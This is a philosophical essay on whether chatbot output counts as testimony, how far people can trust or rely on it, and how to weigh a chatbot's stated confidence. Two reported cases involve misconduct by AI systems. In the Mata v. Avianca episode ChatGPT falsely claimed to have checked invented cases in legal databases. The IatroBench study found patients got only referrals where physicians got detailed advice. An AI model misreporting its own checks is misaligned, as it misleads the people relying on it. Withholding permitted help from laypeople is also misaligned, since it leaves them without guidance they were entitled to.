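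Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), written before today's chatbots existed, proposed a middle category called quasi-testimony. In their example, a member of staff announces over an airport loudspeaker that a flight is boarding. She makes an assertion, and passengers act on it. When a computer produces the same announcement, it sounds the same and passengers learn the same thing, but Freiman and Miller class it as quasi-testimony. As Álvarez and Espinosa quote the definition, the designers must have built the machine to produce output that resembles testimony closely enough in how it strikes the audience. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm that is parasitic on, or sufficiently like, the norm that testimony would have to meet in the same setting.

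The second part can be read in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about the invented article. If every output has to meet the norm, the true statement about the drugs is quasi-testimony but the reference is not, and the man can't know which he has been given until he checks. It is more sensible to apply the norm to the practice as a whole. A lie is still testimony even though it breaks the norm of testimony, and a false boarding announcement is still the sort of statement that ought to have been true. On this reading, both of the chatbot's statements are quasi-testimony, though the reference is defective.

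Álvarez and Espinosa object that the category doesn't fit generative AI. A boarding announcement can almost always be traced to people who intended it and can answer for it, whereas nobody decided that the chatbot should produce this sentence about these two drugs, and nobody could have predicted its exact wording. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* had listed being "prescripted and context restricted" among the differences between machine and human assertion, but that description no longer fits systems that will discuss painkillers and poetry in the same conversation. The objection shows that the link to a responsible human is much weaker for a chatbot's answer than for a boarding announcement, but not that no norm applies. Users and developers both treat an invented reference as a fault and not just as a surprising output, which is enough for a norm that imitates the norm of testimony. Weng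 Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also rejects the category, but argues that once one accepts AI testimony, the "quasi-" is unnecessary.

Part of this dispute is about what the word "assertion" means. In the ArgLab talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Neri Marsili takes a pluralist view, on which machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. That would explain why it seems right to say both that the chatbot claimed the drugs were safe and that nobody claimed this.

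### Instrument readings and technology-based belief

If nobody gave the man their word, perhaps he was relying on an instrument. Almotahari borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, from which people can infer things. A clock is an indicator. So is a person whose flushed face shows that he has a fever, though he becomes an informant when he says so. Sanford Goldberg has defended a similar contrast between belief based on testimony and belief based on instruments. Roughly, a testifier is a thinker, and how well she formed her belief affects whether her hearer's belief is justified. A thermometer has no beliefs, so only its user's reliance on it can be assessed.

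On the instrument account, the man is justified if he has good reason to think that the chatbot's output on such questions is reliably correct. The account also easily accommodates the invented article. A driver who knows that her car's fuel gauge is stuck can still trust its speedometer if she knows it is accurate. Likewise, the chatbot's statements about common drugs and its bibliographic references would be separate readouts from one device, each with its own record of accuracy.

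One objection to this comparison is that a thermometer measures one thing and gives a number, while a chatbot answers almost any question in sentences. Ori Freiman, who co-wrote the paper on quasi-testimony, later concluded that beliefs acquired from chatbots fit neither existing category. Instrument-based beliefs come from signs, such as the position of a needle, and testimony-based beliefs come from a human speaker's sentences. Because a chatbot's sentences have no human speaker, Freiman calls the beliefs people acquire from them technology-based beliefs.

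The use of language is not a strong reason for a third category. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that a pocket calculator already takes questions in a simple language and gives answers in it. Nobody can use one without treating the marks on its screen as numerals. Yet believing a calculator requires the same kind of justification as believing a thermometer. Fitting the thermometer with a speaker that played the words "38 degrees" would not change the kind of justification required.

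The breadth of a chatbot's output matters more. A calculator that gets a thousand varied sums right will almost certainly get the next one right, because it applies the same few procedures to all of them. A chatbot's record on common drugs may reveal little about its reliability on rare ones, and less about its reliability on references, so its users have far more trouble than a thermometer's owner in deciding which past answers to count. That makes a chatbot an unusual instrument, but the man still needs evidence that it is reliable, and classifying his belief as technology-based gives him no way to get that evidence.

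Instruments can also be right by luck. Nikolaj Pedersen argued at UC Irvine that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are not safe, meaning they could too easily have been false. His evidence comes from image classifiers that misidentify a picture after a change to its pixels that no human can see. If a small rewording of the man's question would have produced the opposite answer about the same two drugs, he doesn't know that they can be taken together. He may still be justified in believing it, since he can't tell how close the answer came to being wrong.

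### Human testimony at second hand

Calling the chatbot an instrument leaves out where its sentences come from. People wrote the text it learned from, and many of them knew about drugs. Ted Mark, in another paper at the UC Irvine conference, treats a language model as a system that can generate indirect reports, of the form "an expert would say that p". On his account a user is justified in believing p on the basis of the output under four conditions:

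1. There is a speaker, E, who is an authority on the subject.
2. There exists an utterance in which E asserts that p.
3. The model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
4. The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

Pharmacologists have presumably written that the two drugs are safe together, so the chatbot's first statement can meet the second condition. The reference fails it, because no one ever asserted that the 2014 article exists. Mark's account is the only one so far on which the user's justification fails for the reference but not for the answer, even though the user has the same evidence for both. This result fits the view that justification depends partly on facts a person is unaware of, but conflicts with the view that two beliefs held on the same evidence must be equally justified.

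It is hard to say who E is. The training text contains handbooks, but also advertisements and the guesses of strangers on forums, and the answer the man received does not indicate which of them it reports. The conditions also fit poorly with the idea behind them, because what an expert *would* say about a rare combination of drugs may be something no expert has yet said. Both difficulties shrink when the chatbot first searches for documents and answers from them. If it retrieves the leaflet for his prescription and summarises the section on painkillers, then E is the manufacturer, the utterance is the leaflet's text, and the man can check the summary against it. The indirect-report account describes this arrangement well, which fits John Greco's suggestion at the same conference that different models of AI knowledge may work best for different technologies.

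Reynolds claims a weaker link to human testimony for a model that answers from its training alone. Such a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It does not take responsibility for its answers as a speaker would, but its output may still carry some of the support that the original speakers gave their words. This happens only if the corrections people made to their claims over the years survived both the selection of the training text and the training itself. Otherwise, the old testimony has influenced the output without supporting it.

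This explains why a model can give a correct answer with an unreliable reference, which the instrument account only records. Reynolds predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or exact wording. For example, thousands of documents repeat in different words that two common drugs are safe together, so the claim leaves a strong pattern. A reference is a unique string, and a single wrong page number makes it wrong. A model that works from textual patterns alone can therefore get the claim right and attach a reference whose surnames and journal are only plausible. Reynolds says that such a citation may still be right, but that the way the model produced it gives it less support.

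The same prediction should worry the man also because training tends to lose defeaters. The sentence "safe together" may survive while the qualification "except in patients with kidney disease" does not. After training, a new discovery cannot reach the model's answers unless something brings it in, such as a search of current documents. If the regulator withdrew its approval of the combination last week, the trained model alone could not reflect that in its answers, even though every pharmacist might know it. These are still predictions, and Reynolds proposes experiments to test whether adding routes for new information, such as search, improves answers only on the tasks that need them.

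### Make-believe, and modelling a testifier

Mallory doubts that a chatbot's output means anything. He reviews three kinds of argument for this view. The first is that words refer to things through causal or social links, which a chatbot lacks. The second is that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, which a chatbot also lacks. The third is that speakers follow conventions, which requires the option of doing otherwise, and a chatbot has no such option. If any of these arguments is sound, people who find meaning in chatbot output appear to be deluded. Mallory finds mass delusion implausible and proposes that they are engaged in make-believe.

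Mallory models his account on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that generates things for players to imagine. A doll, for example, makes it true in the game that there is a baby. People can also use a game to learn about the real world. A listener who is told that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot pretends for a moment that Italy is a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory argues that the chatbot's output is also a prop, and that the user imagines someone has answered him. The speaker is a fictional character, but what the user learns about drugs may be true, because the prop was made in a way that ties it to the facts.

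Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also connects language models' output with fiction, but by a different argument. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production constructed by its makers, rather than the world directly, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious instances of that class. On this account, the invented article is unsurprising. A novelist may have her detective cite a monograph on tobacco ash, and the citation is good if it sounds like the detective. Similarly, the chatbot's reference succeeds if its makers count anything that looks like a reference as appropriate, but it fails, even on Ruyant's account, if they also require that the article exist.

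The natural objection to both accounts is that the man is not playing a game, since he has a sore back and is about to swallow a tablet. Mallory answers that people can pretend for serious purposes and without noticing, as they do when they "ask" a calculator for a sum. He applies this to a well-known story about ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. The program's creator thought his secretary was deluded because she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a death on stage, though he concedes that, unlike her employer, he was not there. He also accepts that some users do believe they are dealing with a person.

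Even if the man is pretending, he has to decide which claims to believe outside the pretense. Within it, a helpful pharmacist has told him that the drugs are safe and has named an article. Only the first belief would be true outside the pretense, and nothing within it marks the difference. Mallory says that whether to believe a particular chatbot depends on factors such as its training data and architecture. The fiction account therefore explains what the chatbot's words are, but whether he is justified in believing them remains a question for the study of instruments.

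A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), recommends leaving the classification alone. It criticises what it calls the revisionary stance, which stretches existing concepts to suit AI or invents new ones, as Freiman does, arguing that this does little to answer the questions people face. It proposes modelling AI systems as testifiers without claiming that they are testifiers. Someone choosing between two chatbots that disagree can reason as if choosing between two human experts, just as a physicist can reason about a gas as if it were a collection of billiard balls. The thesis takes its account of such reasoning from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who studied how scientists use analogies that hold in some respects and fail in others.

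Treating a chatbot as a testifier is a practical suggestion, and much of what people know about choosing experts still applies, such as checking their past answers. But the analogy doesn't always hold. A human expert who invented a reference would show herself to be dishonest or wildly careless, and her customers would be right to doubt everything else she told them. Whether an invented reference is grounds for the same doubt about a chatbot depends on how closely such inventions are correlated with its other errors. Someone who models the chatbot as a testifier can leave this inference out, but he needs information about the machine, beyond what the analogy provides, to know that he should.

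### What the classification changes

Suppose the man has seen a good test of this model, in which 80% of its answers about drug interactions were right and 60% of its references were real. If his question is typical and he knows nothing else, he should be about 80% sure that the drugs are safe together and about 60% sure that the article exists. His confidence should be the same whether he thinks of the output as an assertion, an instrument reading or the speech of an imaginary pharmacist. A reductionist about testimony would ask for the same kind of evidence about a human adviser.

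The classification matters more if he has no such evidence. If the chatbot's reply is an assertion, the man can try to claim Burge's default entitlement to believe it. If it is an instrument reading, he needs some reason to think the instrument works, though his friends' good experience with it might be enough. The invented article shows why someone who favours the derivative account can't extend Burge's default to the chatbot on the ground that rational people wrote the text it learned from. The article's author surnames, journal and reference format may all come from real people's writing, but none of those people put them together. The same could be true of the statement about the drugs, and the man can't tell whether it is, so he should want evidence whether the reply is an assertion or an instrument reading. In practice the accounts differ little, since a known error rate of one in five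 would defeat the default anyway, as it did for the hospital adviser's caller.

An assurance theorist will care whether anyone vouches for the answer, as a hospital might for its own chatbot. If no one does, the person asking can treat the answer only as evidence.

The accounts also suggest different reactions to the discovery that the article doesn't exist. Suppose that the man was 80% sure of the answer beforehand. For a human adviser, one might guess that he invents a reference in 1% of the cases where his answer is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, since people who make things up tend to be people who don't know. On those figures, the chance that his answer is right falls from 80% to about 17%:

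$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.20} \approx 0.17$$

For a chatbot the figures might be 30% and 60%, because it often invents references even when its answer is right. Then the chance that the answer is right falls only to about 67%. If it invented references equally often in both cases, the discovery should not change the man's confidence in the answer. These numbers are made up, but they show how someone who thinks of the chatbot as a testifier could overreact to an invented reference, and how someone who treats its references and its answers as unrelated could underreact. The right response depends on how the model's errors are correlated, which has to be measured and can't be settled by classifying its answers as testimony or not.

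A chatbot's output can become ordinary testimony as soon as a person asserts it, whether or not it was testimony already. If the man tells his wife that the two drugs are safe together, he has asserted it, and she can hold him responsible for the claim. Ruyant allows for this, saying that the fictions a model generates can take effect in the world once people appropriate them. But the man's claim is no more reliable than the chatbot's answer was, and his wife can't know that unless he mentions where he got it. Álvarez and Espinosa imagine a speaker who does mention the chatbot. His hearer asks how reliable it is, then how he knows that, and he soon runs out of answers. If the man doesn't mention the chatbot, his wife won't ask these questions and will judge the claim by what she knows of him.

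## Trusting a model and merely relying on it

If the man with the painkiller says he trusts his chatbot, he may mean only that it is usually right. In that case he relies on it, as he relies on his bathroom scales. But he may also feel that the chatbot owes him a right answer and would let him down by giving a wrong one. Philosophers disagree about what this further attitude involves, and so about whether anyone can sensibly take it towards a machine.

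### Good will, commitment and optimism

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as reliance on another person's good will. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, relying on new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper to be careful for the sake of his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to care whether they come to harm. Baier's other example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Sleeping in one day would have disappointed them without letting them down.

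*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier described breaches of trust with the words "betrayed, or at least let down", although later philosophers often credit her with the stronger claim that every breach of trust is a betrayal. Her weaker claim is more useful here, because few people would call a careless answer about painkillers a betrayal, but a customer could fairly say that the pharmacist who gave it had let him down.

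Baier thinks trust is reasonable only if there are good grounds for confidence in the other party's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. A chatbot seems to fail even the weaker test, since something with no attitudes towards its users is indifferent to them. Like a shopkeeper, the company that runs the chatbot has a motive to treat people well, because it may lose customers if the chatbot's answers hurt them. Users can rely on that motive, but it gives the company little reason to correct errors that customers never notice.

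Other philosophers base trust on something other than good will. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any good will. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat what she leaves, I rely on her, but I can complain when she brings less only if we had agreed to share. The reasons to doubt that a chatbot can make assertions are also reasons to doubt that it can make commitments, but patients can trust a hospital that has promised to stand by its chatbot's answers.

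Karen Jones argued in 1996 that trust is a kind of optimism about another person, and that this optimism is a feeling rather than a belief. On this view, a woman who lends her neighbour garden tools trusts him if she is optimistic that he will return them, whether or not she believes he will. Such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People who trust interpret what they see selectively, so they are easier to fool.

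Jones limits trust to things that have wills. "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted," she wrote. She had just mentioned firms and government bodies, so she presumably meant these by "artificial" agents, not chatbots. Still, a person can feel optimism towards something that has no will, just as he can fear a harmless spider. The chatbot replied that the two drugs do not interact significantly "at ordinary doses". A man who merely relies on the chatbot is more likely to ask whether his own dose is ordinary than one who feels warmly towards it, who may assume that it is.

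### The unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that people can have in things that aren't agents. People trust something in this sense when they rely on it without questioning whether it will hold. A walker who trusts the ground thinks about other things. If he tests each step because the field is muddy and full of gopher holes, he relies on the ground without trusting it. This general disposition not to question comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. Nguyen presents it as one form of trust, alongside the kind that people have in each other.

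Baier's test for trust was whether its failure is worse than a disappointment. Nguyen accepts the test and argues that trust in objects can pass it. Climbers speak of ropes that betrayed them, and people feel betrayed by their own shaking hands or failing memory. He argues that unquestioning trust makes an outside thing part of one's own thinking and acting, so its failure feels like the failure of a part of oneself. In the New Statesman (2021), he calls such trust a set of "open pipelines into your mind", which are very efficient but also dangerous. Coliva, in *Hinge trust* (2025), also extends trust to objects, describing a basic trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, holds that people really do trust ladders.

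On Nguyen's account a person can trust a chatbot, and anyone who uses one all day probably will, since nobody can deliberate about every answer. A walker knows at once when the ground gives way, but if the chatbot is wrong about the two drugs, the man may take the tablet, feel fine, and count the answer as another success, even though the risk was real. His unquestioning attitude can therefore grow much faster than his evidence. It also stops him looking for defeaters, such as the warning on the leaflet in the box.

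P. D. Magnus concludes in *On trusting chatbots* that people should not take this attitude towards chatbots at all, and that belief in their output should rest on reflection. That is too strict, because someone who has checked several hundred of a chatbot's spelling corrections can reasonably stop questioning them while still questioning all its answers about drug doses. Keeping the two apart is difficult because both kinds of answer appear in the same window and in the same tone.

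### How people judge familiar sources

Magnus sets good will aside. When an online shop's website shows that a product is out of stock, he believes it without further checks, and he asks whether he could believe a chatbot even to that extent. He couldn't work this out from knowing how the model works, because output quality also depends on training data that companies don't fully disclose. He couldn't rely on a single accuracy figure either, because chatbots differ from one another, change between updates, and do better or worse depending on the topic and the wording of the question. He therefore goes through five methods that people use to judge claims they find online.

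People readily believe an established authority, such as a medical reference book. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be one, because it produces sentences without concern for truth. He argues that it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world they write about. He considers an apparent counterexample, a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which came to represent the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text mixes such records with other writing about the game and about Shakespeare's play, so any model of Othello it has is only part of its model of what people write.

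Even if Magnus is right about this, his conclusion doesn't follow. A tide table has no concern for truth, yet sailors sensibly treat it as an authority because competent people compile it and it has a long record of being right. A chatbot's record could also make it an authority. The real obstacle is Magnus's earlier point about reliability, that a good record on one subject, or from before the last update, may not carry over to the chatbot's current answer.

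Style is another sign of expertise. A person who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the content of a subject while they learn to talk about it. Style stops being a reliable sign when a model is trained to imitate expert prose, because the model can pick up the style without the content.

A reader can also ask whether a claim is plausible in itself. This still works for rejecting absurd answers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure label from his own papers, its answer named the thesis after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see the mistake without knowing what the thesis is. Plausibility gives less support for accepting an answer because, according to Magnus, a chatbot does not separate guesses from assertions, as a sincere speaker would. Plausibility does not help the man with the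 painkiller accept or reject the answer, because he would find it just as plausible that the two drugs are dangerous together.

Someone who knows part of a subject can check a source on that part and, if it does well, believe it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, a different sense of the word from the match between confidence and accuracy. It works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about his thesis directly, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a related, much-discussed argument, its answer could be quite good, but it then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A reader who knew only the much-discussed argument would have found that answer good and so believed what followed about the thesis. Magnus doesn't mention why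 this pattern is to be expected. Laypeople mostly know the parts of a subject that many people have written about, and a model has had the most text to learn from on those same parts, so their knowledge is likely to run out in similar places.

The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. In 2023, two American lawyers submitted a court filing with cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Magnus asks why people should consult a chatbot at all if they are going to check it against better sources. One answer is that some things are much easier to check than to find. The man may not know which ingredient to look for on a long leaflet, but once the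 chatbot has named it he can find the right paragraph in a minute.

Magnus took his examples from ChatGPT 3.5, but many chatbots can now search for documents and link to them. Readers can check an answer against those documents, but only if they open the links. Magnus claims that chatbots frustrate many of the usual methods for deciding what to believe, but he does not claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot.

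### The good informant

Magnus's methods are all ways of looking for a sign that a source is right. Such signs are central to Edward Craig's 1990 account of what the concept of knowledge is for. In the same account, Craig introduced the distinction between informants and indicators, such as clocks. Some writers call indicators mere sources of information.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) explain in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that, for Craig, a good informant must be right and must also have some detectable sign that the inquirer can use to judge whether to rely on her. Suppose that one of two strangers at a station knows which platform the train leaves from. Her knowledge is no use to a traveller who cannot tell which of them has it, but if she wore a railway uniform, he would know whom to ask.

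The uniform only identifies the speaker, but that is enough reason to believe an answer about platforms, because railway staff are nearly always right about them. A model's name is a less useful guide. If one answer in five is wrong and the wrong ones look like the right ones, as with the hospital adviser, recognising the model doesn't show which of its answers to believe.

A model can become a better informant without becoming more accurate. Suppose it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It links to a supporting passage in an official leaflet for 60 of the right answers and, because some leaflets are out of date, for 3 of the wrong ones. A user who looks for the link can be about 95% sure of an answer that has one (60 out of 63) but only about 54% sure of an answer that doesn't (20 out of 37). These invented figures show what Craig's demand adds to accuracy. The man could act on the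 linked answers and take the others to a pharmacist.

People often treat chatbots as informants without looking for any such sign. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users argue with a chatbot, expect it to be consistent, get frustrated when it is evasive, and accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction. Yet when a chatbot says something about its inner states, such as that it finds a problem interesting, the same users treat it as a mere source, like a thermometer. They set the claim aside because a machine produced it, without weighing whether it is true.

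Petruzella argues that this is inconsistent. Treating something as an informant commits a person to judging its claims on the evidence, but people drop that commitment just where keeping it might create moral obligations towards the machine. They may justify this by saying that the model learned to talk about feelings from human text, but it learned to talk about the Battle of Hastings the same way. Petruzella takes no position on whether chatbots have inner states.

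Petruzella takes most seriously the objection that the model's claims about Hastings and its claims about its own inner states have different origins. Historians examined evidence about Hastings and wrote down what they found, and the model learned from their writing. But nobody examined the model's inner states and wrote about them before it was trained. Petruzella replies that people accept each other's reports of pain even though those reports don't come from examining evidence in this way. He adds that people believe a chatbot's factual answers because they can check them, not because they have traced where the answers came from.

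The second reply gives the objector most of what he needs. People can check a large sample of answers about drugs, and the results support the answers they haven't checked. They can't do this for "I find this interesting". People do take notice when a chatbot's output includes "I'm uncertain", which is also a statement about itself, and researchers can compare such statements with its accuracy. So people draw the line roughly where checking stops being possible. Petruzella finds that line suspiciously convenient, and for some people it may be. But he is right that people converse with chatbots as if they were informants, which can mislead them about facts too. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT to confirm that a court case was real got the same words a colleague might have used, but a colleague would usually have looked the case up first, and ChatGPT had not.

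### What recent frameworks require

Two frameworks from 2026 set out what a model would need to deserve trust. Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, published theirs in March. It requires demonstrable competence, which includes distinguishing established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and staying accurate as new information arrives. It also requires falsifiability, meaning that a system should be able to show, on request, what evidence and tools it used and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For the painkiller, that might mean naming the dose or the kidney condition that would make the combination unsafe. The system should also behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of its knowledge and revising its views.

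Karnatak and colleagues published their framework in August, for high-stakes work such as law and medicine. They ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. Taking accuracy for granted, they set three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility:** the system makes its limits clear, tells the user what to do about them, and keeps doing so when he asks again.
- **Epistemic access:** the user can see what supports a claim and why the system chose those sources, and can challenge the answer.
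- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

A system must meet all three, and doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another.

Evidence shows that accuracy and citations are not enough. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, three commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated in response to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim, which is harder to catch than an invented case. The figures apply to the versions tested, but this kind of citation error could persist even in much better tools.

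The third condition is relevant to the man with the painkiller. IatroBench, a benchmark, presented models with the same 22 clinical cases, phrased both as a patient's question and as a physician's. Across five models, the physician's version got more complete guidance. In the motivating example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem was only referred elsewhere. The scenarios describe people for whom the usual referral was unavailable or had already failed, so the cautious answer left them with nothing they could do. Some difference could still be defensible, since a physician can use detailed advice more safely.

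Most of the conditions in both frameworks describe reliability in a broad sense. A competent model is reliable about its subject, and a humble one is reliable about its own limits. Equal treatment, at least in the IatroBench case, means the quality of an answer doesn't depend on who asks. Access and falsifiability give the user grounds for relying on the model, much as a calibration certificate does for a laboratory thermometer. A model that met every condition would be close to Craig's good informant. But if it then gave the man a wrong answer, that would still be a malfunction, and the conditions don't explain why he should feel let down by the model itself.

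Both groups knowingly set aside part of what trust means between people. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthiness has a moral dimension, including sincerity and conscientiousness, but they count the corresponding behaviour as sufficient whatever the system's internal states. Karnatak and colleagues likewise do not assume that the model has beliefs or intentions. This omission matters less than one might expect to someone deciding what to believe. Sincerity matters to hearers mainly because insincere people say false things, and a model that reliably avoided false statements would protect them just as well.

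Mere reliance can't fully replace trust in situations that nobody has tested. Baier notes that trusting someone with a thing usually means leaving her some discretion over how to look after it. People leave a friend in charge of a sick child because they expect her concern for the child to guide her, even in situations they never discussed. A model's test results support relying on it only for questions like those in the test. Good will doesn't guarantee success, and Baier gives the example of a well-meaning babysitter who repaints the nursery purple. But good will gives people a reason for confidence even in situations unlike those on record, and the frameworks offer no substitute for it.

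Some accounts of trustworthiness are easier for a model to satisfy. Simion and Kelp, as summarised by Karnatak and colleagues, hold that a system is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to fulfil the obligations that come with its function. A model could have that disposition without good will, but it seems that a thermometer could too, in which case the word "trustworthy" no longer distinguishes trust from reliance. In her later work, Jones describes a trustworthy person as one who treats the fact that others are counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. A chatbot that became more careful when a user mentioned that he was about to swallow the tablet would at least behave this way. Whether it would be acting for a reason depends on whether it is an agent, and we may not be able to tell that from its behaviour alone.

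### Who answers for the errors

Sceptics think that talk of trusting a model puts responsibility in the wrong place. A model cannot apologise sincerely, pay compensation or lose its licence, so blaming it for a wrong answer excuses its developers. Sanford Goldberg, whose view Nguyen discusses, similarly holds that when a designed object such as a phone fails, the betrayal people feel is really directed at the company that made it. The host of a Prindle Institute podcast, introducing an interview with Nguyen, says that unquestioning trust in devices puts users at the mercy of large corporations.

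Nguyen replies that trust in the makers cannot fully account for trust in the product, for two reasons. First, some technologies, including machine learning systems, have outgrown their makers' ability to understand or control them. Second, a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know whether it will still hold after years of use, not what the manufacturer intended. The second point is correct about belief, since a man could have complete confidence in the company behind his chatbot and still have good reason to doubt the chatbot's output about rare drugs. But neither point shows that the rope or the chatbot is responsible for anything, so the sceptics can accept both.

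Nguyen's first reply does not excuse developers, even though they can't predict each sentence their model produces. A drug manufacturer can't predict which patients will get a rash, but it can measure how often patients do, print the figure on the leaflet and take responsibility for it. A developer can likewise measure how often its model is wrong about drug interactions. The developer is responsible for releasing the model with that error rate and for what it tells users about the rate.

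Users share the responsibility when they have a duty to check. In the case of the invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca*, the court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm for submitting the fictitious opinions and for defending them after others had raised doubts. Karnatak and colleagues agree that verifying the cases was the lawyers' job, but they also fault the system for presenting the cases without a warning and then confirming them when asked. They add that people differ in the time, expertise and databases they have for checking. The lawyers had a professional duty to check and the training to do it. The man with the painkiller has a sore back and only a leaflet to check the advice against, so more of the responsibility for his mistake would fall on the company, and on anyone who had offered him the chatbot as a source of medical advice.

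## What a source's stated confidence is worth as evidence

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can safely take a painkiller with another drug, and it replies that it is 90% sure the two are safe together. Suppose also that researchers have tested the chatbot on many similar questions and found that it was right 70% of the time when it said it was 90% sure. If he has nothing else to go on, he should be 70% sure that the drugs are safe together.

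The stated 90% is evidence about the drugs only insofar as it is connected with the truth, and the test measured that connection. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of how decision-makers should use expert opinion, traces this idea to work by Morris in the 1970s, which compared consulting an expert to running an experiment. The expert's probability sums up what she knows, but her hearer has to treat it as data and work out what it indicates, as he would with bathroom scales that always read three kilos too heavy.

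*Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) uses the term "recalibrated confidence" for the probability that an adviser is right, given the confidence she states. In its example, Anna and Emma both scored 70% on their last maths test. Anna is now 90% confident that she can solve a certain equation, and Emma is 70% confident. But Anna had thought she scored 100% on the test, while Emma had thought she scored 60%. Anna's chance of solving the equation is therefore about 60% and Emma's about 80%, so a classmate who needs help should ask Emma.

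As Emma's case shows, the correction can raise a figure as well as lower it. It can even reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a source is right only 40% of the time when it states 90% confidence, its hearer has a reason to believe the opposite of what it says.

If the man doesn't know how often the chatbot is right when it says it's 90% sure, he has to use his best estimate. Suppose he thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. The average is 70%, so he should again be 70% sure. Taking a stated 90% at face value is reasonable only if his best estimate is that such answers are right 90% of the time.

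### Combining the answer with other evidence

Now suppose a nurse once warned the man about painkillers of this kind, so he thought it only 20% likely that the drugs were safe together. He needs a way to combine this estimate with the chatbot's answer.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) treats another person's credence, or degree of belief, as evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a hearer should multiply their odds on a claim by the likelihood of the other person's report if the claim is true, divided by its likelihood if the claim is false. Few people have any idea what these likelihoods are, so the paper proposes a shortcut called Upco, which multiplies the two people's odds. If a source is known to be miscalibrated, the hearer should replace its stated confidence with how often it is right at that level of confidence.

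The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The man's 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, and the chatbot's 70% gives 0.7/0.3:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\frac{7}{12},\qquad \frac{7}{7+12}\approx 0.37$$

He should end up about 37% sure that the drugs are safe. If he takes the 90% at face value, the second fraction becomes 0.9/0.1, the product is 9/4, and he ends up about 69% sure. With the uncorrected figure, he would go from thinking the combination is probably unsafe to thinking it is probably safe.

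A simpler method is to average the two probabilities, which gives 45%. Easwaran and colleagues object that an average can never be more extreme than the opinions that go into it. If the man's own evidence had also put the claim at 70%, the average would stay at 70%, although he would have two separate reasons to believe it. Multiplying the odds gives 84%. They call this effect "synergy" and argue that the evidence often warrants it.

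The 37% figure depends on three assumptions. First, the test questions must resemble the man's question, which is the reference-class problem again. Second, his own 20% must be sound. If things he considers 20% likely turn out to be true 35% of the time, his figure needs correcting just as the chatbot's does, and he should end up about 56% sure. Third, his evidence and the chatbot's must be independent. Among cases where the drugs are safe, and among cases where they aren't, each answer from the chatbot must be as likely when the nurse gives a warning as when she doesn't. The evidence isn't independent if the nurse got her warning from a leaflet that the chatbot also drew on, because the chatbot's answer would already take the warning into account.

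The calculation also treats 70% as the strength of the chatbot's evidence alone, which is correct if about half the drug pairs in the test were safe. Suppose instead that only 20% were, and that the man's 20% is just this base rate, with no warning from a nurse behind it. In the test, 70% of the pairs that the chatbot called safe with 90% confidence were safe, even though safe pairs were rare. That 70% already reflects the base rate, so he should be 70% sure. Multiplying the odds would count the rarity of safe pairs twice. (It is a coincidence that the mistaken method gave nearly the same figure.)

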